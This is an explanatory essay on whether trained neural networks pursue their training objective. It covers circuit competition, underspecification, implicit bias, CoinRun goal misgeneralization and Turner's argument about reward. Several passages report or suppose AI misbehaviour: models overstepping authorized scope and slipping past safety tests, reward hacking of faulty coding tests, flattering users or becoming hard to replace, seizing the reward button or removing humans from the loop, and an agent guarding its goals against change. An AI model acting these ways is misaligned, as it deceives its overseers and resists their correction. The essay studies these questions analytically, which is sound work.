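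How fast a network can learn a strategy also matters, especially early in training. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small transformers on modular division and measured how long each network took to memorize random answers containing the same amount of information. By their fitted formula, a dataset that fills 10% of a network's capacity takes about 37 passes through the data to memorize, and one that fills 40% takes about 1,030. Smaller networks often learned the general rule first, even when they had room to memorize everything. Larger ones memorized first and learned the rule later, which is called grokking. The network size at which memorizing became faster than learning the rule predicted where grokking began, though with a consistent offset. On this evidence, the first strategy to take over is often the one the network learns fastest.

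Which circuits survive training can also depend on their initial state. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo et al., 2024) studies networks that do modular addition by placing numbers around circles, each with a different frequency. Many circles are present at the start but only a few survive, and those with a stronger initial signal and gradient are more likely to. More circles survive in networks with more room to represent them, as one would expect if they compete for limited space.

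The training method also affects how many neurons a network uses. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks on a similar task and measured a layer of 256 neurons. With a standard method, the weights leading out of the layer were concentrated in the equivalent of about 154 neurons, and 84 neurons were nearly unused. Rescaling the gradients so that every neuron received a signal of the same size raised the equivalent number to 254. The networks still used the same algorithm and their training loss stayed within a few percent of the original, though accuracy on new examples fell from 99.8% to 97.6%. The training objective does not explain why the 84 neurons went nearly unused, since a different training method kept them in use at almost the same loss.

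Idle neurons, unlike bankrupt firms, remain available for use. Sager and colleagues found that the networks with concentrated circuits adapted about twice as fast when the task changed from addition to subtraction, largely by using their idle neurons.

Competing circuits may even share parts. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, trained small transformers to label a handwritten character after seeing two labelled examples. Early in training, the network copied the label of the matching example. Later it switched to remembering which label usually went with the character and looking for that label among the two. Both strategies used nearly the same second layer, and the first could emerge quickly only because that layer was developing at the same time for the slower second strategy.

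Some researchers have found no competition between circuits. *MINAR* (2026) examines a network that learned the Bellman–Ford algorithm for finding shortest paths. The network generalized almost as soon as its training loss settled. Its early circuit was larger than the final one, but the early circuit needed the extra parameters, so the penalty on parameters trimmed a single working circuit rather than removing a rival. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports that transformers follow the same reasoning paths whether or not they have grokked, and argues that grokking adds memorized facts to existing circuits.

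Where circuits do compete, the survivors look as if they had been chosen for lowering the training loss efficiently, given what the rest of the network was doing and how the training method divided its signals. This supports a modest form of the as-if description. *Pruning as Evolution* (2026) applies equations from population biology to groups of parameters and treats fitness in a similarly limited way, as a local signal of how much a group contributes to learning rather than a reward to maximize. A circuit can survive this process without representing the loss.

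In one respect, circuits are better aligned with their network's objective than genes are with their organism's. The t-haplotype in mice spreads, despite harming its carriers, because males with one copy pass it to more than half of their offspring. A circuit can't spread in a similar way under plain gradient descent, which changes every connection in the direction that lowers the whole network's loss. Uneven training signals and the penalty on large parameters complicate this, but neither gives a circuit its own means of being inherited.

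### Actions inside a policy

In reinforcement learning, the competitors can be actions. A policy's probabilities add up to 1, so one action can become more likely only if others become less likely. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that the learning rule in a simple model of reinforcement has the same form as natural selection if one reads the weights on the responses as shares of a population and the rewards as fitness.

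Here the covariance in the Price equation is no longer zero. Suppose a policy chooses equally often between three actions with average rewards of 1, 2 and 3. An update then multiplies each action's probability by its average reward and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The new probabilities are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and the average reward rises from 2 to 2⅓. The covariance term accounts for all the increase, since no action's own reward changed. *Lotka-Volterra competition mechanism embedded in a decision-making method* (2019) shows that in one method for choosing between options with unknown payoffs, the choice probabilities, averaged over many runs, follow the equation ecologists use for species competing for a common resource.

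This selection among actions is the closest parallel within a single network to the market for bread, and it gives a good reason to expect high reward in situations the policy often encounters. But it selects actions in particular situations. For the trash-collecting robot, "put this wrapper in the can" is selected because it led to a button press more often than "leave it on the floor" did, and neither action needs to refer to the button.

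In a real network, the actions are also not separate lineages, because the same parameters determine what the robot does in every room. Rewarding the robot for binning a paper cup makes it more likely to bin an envelope, even in a room where it has never received a reward. The probability of binning the envelope depends on which objects the network treats as similar, and no selection among actions has taken place in that room to correct it.

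### Networks that developers compare

Developers do select among whole networks. They often train several with different hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that gradient descent does not adjust, and keep the one that performs best. They also save copies of a network during training, called checkpoints, and may choose an earlier one over the last.

Population-based training, which Max Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2017, makes networks compete during training. Many networks train in parallel, and at intervals the weaker ones receive copies of the stronger ones' parameters, with slightly altered hyperparameters. Frank treats methods of this kind as selection at two levels, with gradient descent inside each network and replacement between them. Suppose that four networks score 60, 62, 70 and 72 on a test, and that a copy of the best replaces the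 worst. The average rises from 66 to 69. If each network then gains 2 points from further training, the average reaches 71. The first 3 points come from the covariance term of the Price equation, since one network was eliminated and another copied, and the other 2 come from change within each lineage.

Developers select these networks by a score that need not be the training loss. For translation, Jaderberg and colleagues selected networks by BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches reference translations, while gradient descent optimized the probability of each word. If selection were strong enough, one might describe the winning network as if it maximized BLEU, although gradient descent never optimized BLEU directly.

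Selection among trained networks is usually weak because training a large network is expensive. If the scores of different runs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 10 runs scores on average about 1.5 points above the mean, and the best of 100 about 2.5. If half the variance in scores is measurement noise, the top scorer of 100 runs is actually only about 1.25 points better than an average run. Selection in a market or a species can continue for thousands of rounds, but a developer may choose only a few times among a few dozen networks.

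Developers also judge finished models by their cost, speed, benchmark results and behaviour in safety tests. They may choose a model that is much cheaper to run over one with a slightly lower loss. In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

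Safety tests can filter out only the models whose failures they reveal. Suppose that 10 of 100 candidate models would overstep their instructions, 8 in tests and 2 only in situations the tests don't include. A developer who rejects every model that fails is left with 92, 2 of which would still overstep in those situations. All 92 would look well behaved to anyone who had only the test results. This is a version of the survivorship problem that Alchian illustrated with Borel's coin-tossers.

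Users also choose between released models, and companies retire those that too few people use. Over many generations, this selection could come closest to the economists' argument, because models have rivals and unsuccessful ones disappear. But it favours models that people keep using. A model can keep its users by being useful, and perhaps also by flattering them or becoming hard to replace. If market selection made models act as if they maximized anything, it would be something closer to adoption than to the loss or reward used to train them.

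## Many networks with the same low loss

A developer cannot use training loss to choose between two networks that have the same loss. Gradient descent cannot separate them either, because it follows only the slope of the loss. If the networks behave differently on inputs that were not in the training data, calling both maximizers of the training objective does not tell us which behaviour to expect.

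### Two weights and one example

Suppose a network multiplies its two inputs by weights w₁ and w₂ and adds the results. It is trained on one example, with input (1, 1) and target output 2. The loss is (w₁ + w₂ − 2)², which is zero whenever the weights sum to 2, as they do at (1, 1) and (3, −1). The network is overparameterized, meaning that it has more parameters than it needs to fit the training data exactly.

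The loss has the same slope, 2(w₁ + w₂ − 2), for both weights, so each step of gradient descent changes them by the same amount and the difference between them stays constant. From (0, 0), both weights rise together until they reach (1, 1). A network that starts at (3, −1) already has zero loss and zero slope, so its weights never change. Given the new input (1, 0), the first network outputs 1 and the second outputs 3. Both have zero loss, so the loss doesn't favor either one. On the input (5, 5), both output 10, because that input is a multiple of the training example. The two networks disagree only when the two input numbers are unequal, which never happened in training.

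### Trained networks that fit equally well

Real networks have far more of this freedom. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues took a standard set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes and replaced every label with a random one. A network with about 1.65 million parameters still learned the assigned label of every training image, but it scored only 9.8% on new images, about what guessing would give. When trained on the true labels, the same network also scored 100% on the training images, but it scored 85.8% on new ones. Neither run used the usual protections against overfitting, such as a penalty on large parameters.

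Since the network could fit any labels, it could presumably also have fitted the true training labels while misclassifying most other images. Gradient descent did not lead to such a network, and the training loss cannot explain why. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), a philosophical analysis of these results, describes the puzzle as how a learning algorithm can generalize well when the class of functions it can learn is not simple. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues that simple linear models can also fit noise and still predict well, and that a learning method needs only a soft preference for some solutions and does not have to rule out the others.

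Testing a network on new images of the same kind shows whether it has merely memorized labels, but not how it will behave on images of a different kind. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many networks that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, which sets choices such as the initial parameters. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary images did little to predict its accuracy on pixelated ones.

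Their epidemic example shows why more careful fitting would not help. In a simple model of an epidemic, each infected person infects β others per day at the start and stays infectious for D days on average. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day. This rate is 0.3 when β = 0.8 and D = 2, and also when β = 0.4 and D = 10. Both pairs of values would fit the first weeks of case counts equally well, but the model predicts that about 8% of the population will be infected at the peak with the first pair and about 40% with the second.

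D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with cases where the wrong rule gets the lowest loss on the training data. If doctors tend to draw ink marks around suspicious moles, the best predictor on that data will use the ink, and every well-trained network should make the same mistake on moles without it. When training is underspecified, the networks fail in different ways. Disagreement between runs is therefore evidence that the objective doesn't determine how the network behaves on the inputs where they disagree. Agreement is weaker evidence that the objective does determine the behavior, because the runs may agree due to something else they share, such as their architecture.

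Networks with nearly the same pretraining loss can also differ in how well they generalize after fine-tuning. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small transformers that differed only in their seeds. The training text stated geometric facts about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, and named each city only by a code. Yang and Park then fine-tuned every network to give the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them. The final pretraining losses were within 5% of each other, but accuracy on questions that mixed the two groups of cities ranged from 7% to 50%. Of the 27 networks with the lowest pretraining loss, only two were among the 15 best on mixed questions, about as many as one would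 expect by chance.

Yang and Park traced much of the difference to how the networks represented the cities. When they trained a poor network to match a good one's internal activity, its accuracy on mixed questions rose to about 28%. When they trained it to match the good network's next-token probabilities, its accuracy stayed at 7%, although the two networks' predictions became more alike. Two networks can therefore agree on most of the text they were trained on and still respond very differently to the same later training. Yang and Park repeated the first result in language models of 160 and 410 million parameters, which others had pretrained several times from different seeds. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) released 45 new runs of this kind.

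On familiar text, two networks with little excess loss must both be close to the true next-token probabilities, and so to each other. This fits the results of *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025), which compared the next-token probabilities of models trained from different seeds. After a phase of divergence, the larger models became more alike again late in training, but the smaller ones never did. The models also agreed more reliably on frequent words than on rare ones.

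### What breaks the tie

In the two-weight example, the starting point determines which of the equally well-fitting networks training produces. The architecture can also determine this. If it forces the network to use one weight for both inputs, as a convolutional network reuses its weights across an image, the only solution is (1, 1), and every such network outputs 1 for the input (1, 0).

How much a network's initial parameters matter depends on how it is trained. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) varied the size of the random initial parameters in an image classifier. With plain minibatch gradient descent at a low learning rate, training accuracy passed 99.5% at every size, but accuracy on new images fell from 85.0% for the smallest initial parameters to 58.6% for the largest. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 hardly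 changed this gap. The gap shrank to 4.3 points with the optimizer Adam and disappeared with a well-tuned standard recipe that included a penalty on large parameters.

Suppose we add such a penalty, 0.01 × (w₁² + w₂²), to the loss of the two-weight network and train with a learning rate of 0.1. Each step then shrinks the difference between the weights by 0.2%, so the difference halves about every 350 steps. A network that starts at (3, −1) slowly moves along the line of good fits and ends very near (1, 1). Without the penalty, it would stay at (3, −1).

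Gradient descent can favour particular solutions even without an added penalty, a tendency researchers call its implicit bias. Starting from (0, 0), it reaches the point on the line w₁ + w₂ = 2 that is closest to the origin. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues note in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) that, in general, when a linear model trained with squared error has more weights than the data can determine, gradient descent starting from the origin converges to the solution with the shortest weight vector.

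Their own theorem concerns classifiers, where the bias can be the same from every starting point. Suppose that a linear classifier with two weights gives each input the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and answers "yes" if the score is positive. The input (1, 0) has the label "yes", and (0, −2) has the label "no". With a common kind of loss, which shrinks exponentially as the scores become more decisive, the total is

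e^(−w₁) + e^(−2w₂)

Any two positive weights classify both examples correctly. Making the weights larger always lowers the loss, so they grow without limit and never settle, but the answers depend only on their ratio. If the steps are infinitely small and both weights start at zero, then after time t

w₁ = log(1 + t) and w₂ = ½ log(1 + 4t)

The ratio w₂/w₁ therefore tends to ½. At that ratio, the classifier's boundary, the line where the score is zero, is 0.89 from both examples. Any other ratio puts the boundary closer to at least one of them, and with equal weights the nearest is only 0.71 away. The distance from the boundary to the nearest example is called the margin, and gradient descent ends up maximizing it even though the loss has no term for it. The ratio also affects predictions on new inputs. For (1, −1.5), the classifier with ratio ½ outputs "yes" and the one with equal weights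 outputs "no".

Soudry and colleagues proved that the same thing happens for any data that a linear classifier can separate, provided the steps are small enough. As the scores grow, the examples nearest the boundary contribute almost all of the gradient. An example with a score of 5 contributes about 150 times as much as a similar one with a score of 10. But convergence is very slow. In the two-example case, the loss is about 0.012 and the ratio is 0.65 at t = 100. By t = 1,000,000 the loss has fallen by a factor of 10,000, but the ratio is still 0.55. Training stops at a finite time, so a real classifier may remain some way from the maximum margin even when its loss is tiny.

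*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the maximum margin as playing the same role in classification as the smallest weights do in linear regression. According to *Position* (2026), later work extended the result to homogeneous deep networks, in which scaling up all the parameters scales up the output. In experiments on small image classifiers, the margin kept growing after the networks stopped making training errors. Soudry and colleagues add that the bias comes from gradient descent and that using an optimizer such as Adam changes it.

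### Naming the bias as well as the loss

These results suggest that training acts as if it minimizes the loss and, among networks with equally low loss, picks the one with the smallest weights or the largest margin. In the linear cases this description is exact, and it lets us predict things that the loss alone does not. For example, anyone who knows that the two-weight network started at (0, 0) can predict its answer to (1, 0) without looking at its trained weights. The modified loss in the section on local search corrects the as-if description in the same way.

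But the added quantity often has little to do with the task. Suppose the second input of the two-weight network is a length, and we record it in decimetres instead of metres. The training example becomes (1, 10), still with target 2. Gradient descent from (0, 0) now ends near (0.02, 0.2), and the network's output for the input (1, 0) is 0.02 instead of 1. The loss is zero in both cases, but changing the units changes which zero-loss weights are smallest. A description of the bias must therefore also specify the optimizer, the starting point and the input encoding.

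For large networks, nobody can yet specify the bias precisely enough to predict much of their behaviour. A researcher could infer it from what a finished network does, but a bias fitted to all of that behaviour explains no more than a function that assigns 1 to whatever a system does. Adding the bias to the loss also only describes the training process. A network with small weights does not act to keep them small, just as a firm that survives need not be trying to survive. Identifying the bias therefore helps us predict which network training will produce, but it does not support the claim that the network pursues the loss, the bias or their sum.

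### The coin at the end of the level

Agents with different goals can earn the same reward in training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. The only reward was 10 for collecting a coin, which ended the level. In all 100,000 automatically generated training levels, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall. An agent that sought the coin, one that ran to the wall and one that kept moving right would all have earned the same reward.

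The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers called this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue an unintended goal. Agents trained with different random seeds consistently behaved this way, so in this case something other than the objective made the runs agree. The researchers suggest that running right was easier to learn.

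An agent that ignores the coin will still often bump into it, so Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. The trained agent missed the coin somewhat less often than that, so the coin may have had a slight influence. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent got the coin in 59.1% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. According to the paper, the difference is small enough that it could come from the trained agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

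The researchers also tested whether the agent was seeking the end wall or simply moving right. The agent had an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated future reward to help train the actor. The critic's estimates were highest at the end wall, and whether a coin was present made no noticeable difference. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor went through it and kept moving right in all 114 cases in which the agent reached it. The critic's estimates are the closest thing in this system to an internal representation of reward, and the actor did not act to keep them high. This counts against the procedural reading for this agent, at least if the estimate in that reading is the critic's.

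The agent's behaviour in the ordinary levels with moved coins is consistent with it pursuing reward all along but having a mistaken belief about where to find it. The agent saw only the current image and had no memory, so it could not have noticed that reaching the right-hand end no longer gave reward. But this interpretation leaves "it maximizes reward" with little content, because we would need to know the supposed belief to predict where the agent would run, and we could learn that belief only by watching where it ran.

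The objective can also leave open how much an agent values something that is only useful for earning reward. In another game, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. The training reward had not distinguished an agent that used keys only to open chests from one that collected them for their own sake.

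The researchers proposed distinguishing a wrong goal from incompetence by comparing two explanations of an agent's path: the agent is heading for some square on a grid, or it is following an arbitrary rule linking what it sees to its next move. They tested the method on a scripted path that led competently to the place where the goal used to be, and it gave a 99.99% probability that the path was goal-directed. The probability was 7% for a path that wandered at random until it crossed a memorized route. Because the list of possible goals is fixed in advance, a wandering path cannot count as perfect pursuit of a goal made up to match it.

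### How much evidence settles a goal

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result, then trained an agent with the coin placed anywhere in the last 20% of each level. That agent found the coin wherever it was placed. But in a maze game where the goal was a piece of cheese in or near the top right corner, the agent kept using position as a guide until the training levels spread the cheese over quite a large region.

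The extra levels with randomly placed coins resolved one ambiguity, but they did not separate "go to the coin" from "obtain reward", because touching the coin always brought the reward. Separating the two would require levels where the coin gives no reward or where reward comes from another source.

A situation that separates two goals may also be too rare to affect training, like the one room in 100,000 where the robot's button works without any trash. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows that goal misgeneralization is possible when training approximately maximizes expected reward, but not when it approximately minimizes worst-case regret. Regret is the gap between the reward an agent gets and the best it could have got, and minimizing the worst case makes a rare situation count as much as a common one. In experiments on simple grid worlds, regret-based methods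 were more robust, although they did not always find the policy that the theory describes.

An agent can choose consistently between goals that training never compared. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach one kind of object in a maze, such as a red cross, and then trained some of them on a second kind. They tested each agent in mazes containing two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. Training had not required consistent choices between these objects. But when the researchers gave each object a single score per agent, the scores correctly predicted the preferred object in about 90% of held-out pairs. The agents therefore behaved roughly as if they were maximizing these scores, which the training objective did not specify.

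Those rankings depended on training history. Agents kept some preference for features of their first goal after training on the second. The two-weight network shows how this can happen. After learning to output 2 for the input (1, 1), it has the weights (1, 1). If it then trains on the input (1, 0) with a target of 3, only the first weight has a nonzero gradient, so the network ends at (3, 1). A network trained only on the second task, starting from (0, 0), would end at (3, 0). Both do equally well on the second task, but for the input (0, 1) the first network outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. Brown and Young model an agent's preferences in much the same way, as a few hidden quantities that each stage of training changes just enough to satisfy that stage's objective.

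Their model has 57 fitted parameters for 298 agents. When they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the choices of agents with two. A repaired as-if description needs forecasts like this, based on the training history rather than on the behaviour being predicted. The model has been tried only in small mazes, with one network design and one seed per agent. The features that matter also seem to vary between settings. Brown and Young found that shape usually influenced choices more than colour, but in one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

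### When the data outnumber the parameters

Large language models are not overparameterized in the usual sense during pretraining. Chinchilla, for example, was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and its loss stayed far above zero. There may therefore not be many networks that fit the pretraining data exactly, and Fehlauer and colleagues' results suggest that large models come to make similar predictions on ordinary text.

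Networks can have the same training loss and behave differently outside the training distribution even when there are far more examples than parameters and no network fits them exactly. Suppose that the two-weight network trains on a million examples in which the second input always equals the first, with enough random error in the targets that no weights fit them exactly. If the loss is lowest when the weights sum to 2, then (1, 1) and (3, −1) have the same loss but output 1 and 3 on the input (1, 0). One example in which the inputs differ would do more to distinguish them than another million in which they match. Likewise, training on 100,000 CoinRun levels did not determine the agent's goal, because the coin was in the same place in all of them.

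Later stages of training are closer to the usual picture. D'Amour and colleagues note that fine-tuning sometimes uses only a few hundred labelled examples, which a network with hundreds of millions of parameters can easily fit. The result then depends heavily on the starting point, which is the pretrained network. In Yang and Park's experiments, networks whose parameters moved less during fine-tuning tended to do better on mixed questions. When Yang and Park limited how fast the internal representations could change, networks with poor representations could no longer fit even the ordinary questions well. Accuracy on those questions then became a much better guide to accuracy on the mixed ones than it had been when training scores were almost perfect.

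In reinforcement learning, a language model generates its own attempts, so the amount of data has no fixed limit, but the variety of situations is limited. Suppose that developers train a model on 10,000 programming tasks and score each attempt with a set of tests. If the tests are sound, a model that aims to pass them earns the same reward as one that aims to write the program the user wanted, whether they make one attempt at each task or a thousand. If some tests are faulty and the model finds a way to exploit them, training favours the attempts that pass, and so favours the aim of passing tests. To find out which aim a model has learned, an experimenter has to make the two conflict. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) does this by giving copies of a model opposite beliefs about what its grader rewards.

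## Reward as a training signal rather than a goal

A model that has learned to pass faulty tests might not have the reward computed from the results as a goal. In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argues that reinforcement learning does not generally produce agents whose main goal is reward. His argument depends on what reward does in a single update, what a network is computing when the first updates occur, what selection for reward can favour, and how much of the world an agent explores. Critics have objected to each of these points, and Turner has since withdrawn one of his arguments.

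### Reward inside the update

REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, dates from 1992. After the policy takes action a in situation s, the training program changes the parameters θ by

Δθ = η R ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability the policy gave to the action, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. η is the learning rate and R is the reward, or the return if the attempt has many steps. Reward only multiplies the step. Doubling it has the same effect as doubling the learning rate, and a negative reward reverses the step. The policy takes in s and outputs probabilities, so R need not be among its inputs.

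Suppose a policy has two actions, A and B, with adjustable scores a and b. The probability of A is eᵃ/(eᵃ + eᵇ). Both scores start at 0, so the actions are equally likely. A brings a reward of 1 and B a reward of 10. With a learning rate of 1, if the policy draws A, the update raises a to 0.5 and lowers b to −0.5, and the probability of A goes from 0.5 to 0.73. A second draw of A raises it to 0.82. Neither update depends on B's reward, because the policy has not tried B.

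These two updates lowered the policy's average reward from 5.5 to about 2.6. The formula guarantees improvement only on average over the actions the policy might draw. If the first draw had been B, the update would have made B almost certain. The policy's reward after one update averages 6.7 over the two possible first draws.

Engineers usually subtract a baseline, such as the average reward so far, from each reward so that a mediocre action doesn't become more likely merely because its reward is positive. With a baseline of 5.5, drawing A, which has a reward of 1, would make A less likely. But if the program had only ever drawn A, its estimated baseline would be 1, the same as A's reward, and the updates would stop.

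Turner first wrote that reward reinforces the computations that led to it. He corrected this in November 2022, because it is not true of policy-gradient methods in general, and now says that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. The policy-gradient formula supports the narrower wording. Each update changes the parameters in the direction that most quickly makes a rewarded action more probable, which can include changing parts of the network that had made the action less probable.

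### What the network was doing at the time

Turner gives the example of a person who goes out for pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, which makes the decisions that led to it more likely in future. The thoughts behind those decisions were mostly about the friends, the shop and the slice on the plate, so the person becomes more inclined to act on thoughts like these. If the person had instead been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, they would become more inclined to act for the sake of reward. An agent can therefore come to pursue reward, but this happens most directly when it already acts for that reason.

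Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater" when thinking about the trash-collecting robot. Suppose the robot learns that pressing the button changes its own parameters. Its training has strengthened habits of spotting trash and picking it up, and these habits give it no reason to want its parameters changed. Turner therefore doesn't expect the robot to become a reward optimizer, though he thinks capable agents will have some weaker, secondary interest in reward, and he accepts that some people value reward for its own sake.

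A critic might reply that an untrained robot could think "putting trash away leads to reward" and have that thought strengthened. Turner answers that, in a room with blue walls, it could equally think "putting trash away leads to the wall being blue", and asks why anyone would single out either thought. The comparison is a little unfair to the critic, because the wall is blue whatever the robot does, so a thought about the wall cannot help it choose between actions. A thought that correctly links actions to reward can, particularly when the actions that earn reward differ from those that put trash away. Turner therefore needs to claim that a network has no such thought when training starts. That is plausible for a robot that begins with random parameters, the case he had in mind.

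### The target of training and the target of the policy

Some readers thought Turner was attacking a view that few people held. According to some of its co-authors, *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) had already distinguished the objective used in training from the one a network ends up with. Eric Drexler had written in *Reframing Superintelligence*, also from 2019, that reinforcement learning systems are not equivalent to reward-seeking agents. Another researcher recalled that as early as 2016 they had heard REINFORCE explained as "upweighting" successful attempts.

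As evidence that the mistake was common, Turner points to an often-cited survey, which states that the agent's job is to find a policy that maximizes a long-run measure of reinforcement. This correctly describes the problem the learning algorithm is meant to solve, but if "agent" means the trained policy, it is the claim Turner denies. He also quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who had earlier complained that even experts sometimes speak sloppily, as if agents planned to maximize future reward. Turner thinks many of these experts believe it, and says he did too, after a doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning.

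One way to avoid the ambiguity is to say that reward is the target of the training algorithm and leave open what the policy's target is. The 2023 post *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* calls Turner's claims true and important but restates them more narrowly, and its title assigns the target to the people who design the training. A policy that training has optimized for reward also need not be the policy that is optimal for reward. Suppose that taking over the button would earn the robot more reward than any amount of tidying. The optimal policy would then take over the button, but training might not produce that policy or anything close to it.

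According to Turner, Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, argued in a talk to alignment researchers that trained policies would by default maximize reward in new situations too, though he later seemed to soften this. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024), which Bengio wrote with lead author Michael Cohen and others, makes a more conditional claim about systems that plan over long periods. It argues that if an advanced system has the objective of maximizing its reward, the prospect of people withholding that reward gives it a strong incentive to take them out of the loop. Turner could accept this for an agent that has that objective, but he disputes the inference that a system trained on reward will have reward as its objective.

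### Selection for whatever comes with reward

People often support that step with the selection argument. Turner first replies that the same argument would wrongly predict that natural selection for inclusive fitness produced creatures that pursue it. He then argues more specifically that selecting for reward selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent receives reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects as for reaching the goal.

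The premise is correct as long as the reward matches the task perfectly, but Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human preferences, objected that in practice it doesn't. He argued that a policy with a sophisticated understanding of the world will tend to do better by choosing actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, and he expects gradient descent to favour the reward-seeking policy over time. Suppose that the robot faces 1,000 kinds of room, and that in 30 of them the owner's button presses don't match the task. In one room the owner rewards a clear floor even if the trash is under the rug, and in another the owner overlooks anything small. A robot that works out what the owner will reward gets reward in those 30 rooms that a robot that cares only about binning trash would miss.

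Training in those rooms pushes the robot away from binning trash, but not necessarily towards pursuing reward. The robot could learn a separate habit for each room, such as sweeping trash under the rug in one of them. Separate habits seem easier to learn when there are only two such rooms, but with thousands of unrelated exceptions, a general rule about what gets rewarded might be easier, at least for a network that already has the concepts to express it.

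Turner acknowledges that if an agent trains on many tasks, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, all of them could strengthen a computation concerned with reward, while only mazes strengthen maze-solving. He notes that training selects just as strongly for agents that simply do the rewarded activities. But equal selection does not determine whether an agent develops one motive that covers every task or many narrow ones, and modern language models train on a very large number of tasks.

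### Convergence theorems and what the agent tries

Some theorems appear to show that reinforcement learning must end with a reward-maximizing policy, because they give conditions under which an algorithm converges to the best policy for its reward function. One such algorithm, value iteration, keeps an estimate of the value of every state and repeatedly updates it from the values of the states that can follow. Suppose that ordinary life brings a reward of 1 per step, which is worth 10 in total with a discount factor of 0.9. A drug on the other side of the world, 20 steps away, brings a single reward of 1,000, which is worth about 122 after discounting. After enough updates, the estimate for the agent's present state reflects the value of the drug, and the best policy is to set out for it.

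Turner argues that the theorems do not describe real agents, giving the example that people know drugs are rewarding, yet most don't travel across the world to take them. The theorems assume very wide exploration. For Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, the usual proof requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state without end. A real agent that tried everything even once would soon destroy itself, so sensible training won't explore that way. Turner argues that such training also won't make the agent explore seizing its own reward, so the theorems give no reason to expect an agent that does.

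How much this matters depends on how hard the better action is to find. In the game with actions A and B, the policy would draw A ten times in a row about one time in six, and a thousand times in a row about 2% of the time. It would almost certainly draw B eventually, and a single draw would be enough to make the policy favor it. If the action worth 10 instead lies at the end of a particular sequence of 20 choices, and the policy makes each of them with probability 0.1, the chance of completing the sequence in one attempt is 1 in 10²⁰. The chance of at least one success in a billion attempts would be about one in 100 billion, and without a success, the reward would not affect any update.

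Exploration is less of a barrier for some systems than for Turner's robot. A simulated agent can destroy itself a million times and easily be reset. A language model doesn't start by choosing at random. If it has read about the trick and makes each of the 20 choices correctly with probability 0.9, it completes the sequence in about 12% of attempts. Without the theorem, training isn't guaranteed to produce a reward optimizer, but it still could, just as it often produces good image classifiers without a guarantee.

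The same opportunities for reward may have quite different effects on different pretrained models. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, built to study when models learn to cheat. The researchers found it harder than expected to elicit cheating with reinforcement learning. They suspect that the Qwen 3 models they used tend not to carry a habit of cheating from one coding problem to another. In separate experiments that trained models on examples, the GPT-OSS family generalized the habit much more readily. The finding about the two model families is early, and the researchers did not present it as a test of Turner's argument.

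### An agent that protects its goals

Turner adds that a capable agent may deliberately avoid the button. Suppose the robot already cares about putting trash away and understands that pressing the button would make it care about the button instead. Pressing it would lead to more trash on the floor, so the robot leaves it alone. Turner thinks this reasoning applies to most goals an agent might acquire, and that it also explains why people avoid experiences they expect would change what they care about. He accepts that an agent might press the button by accident early in training, and recommends keeping the button away until the agent can foresee the consequences.

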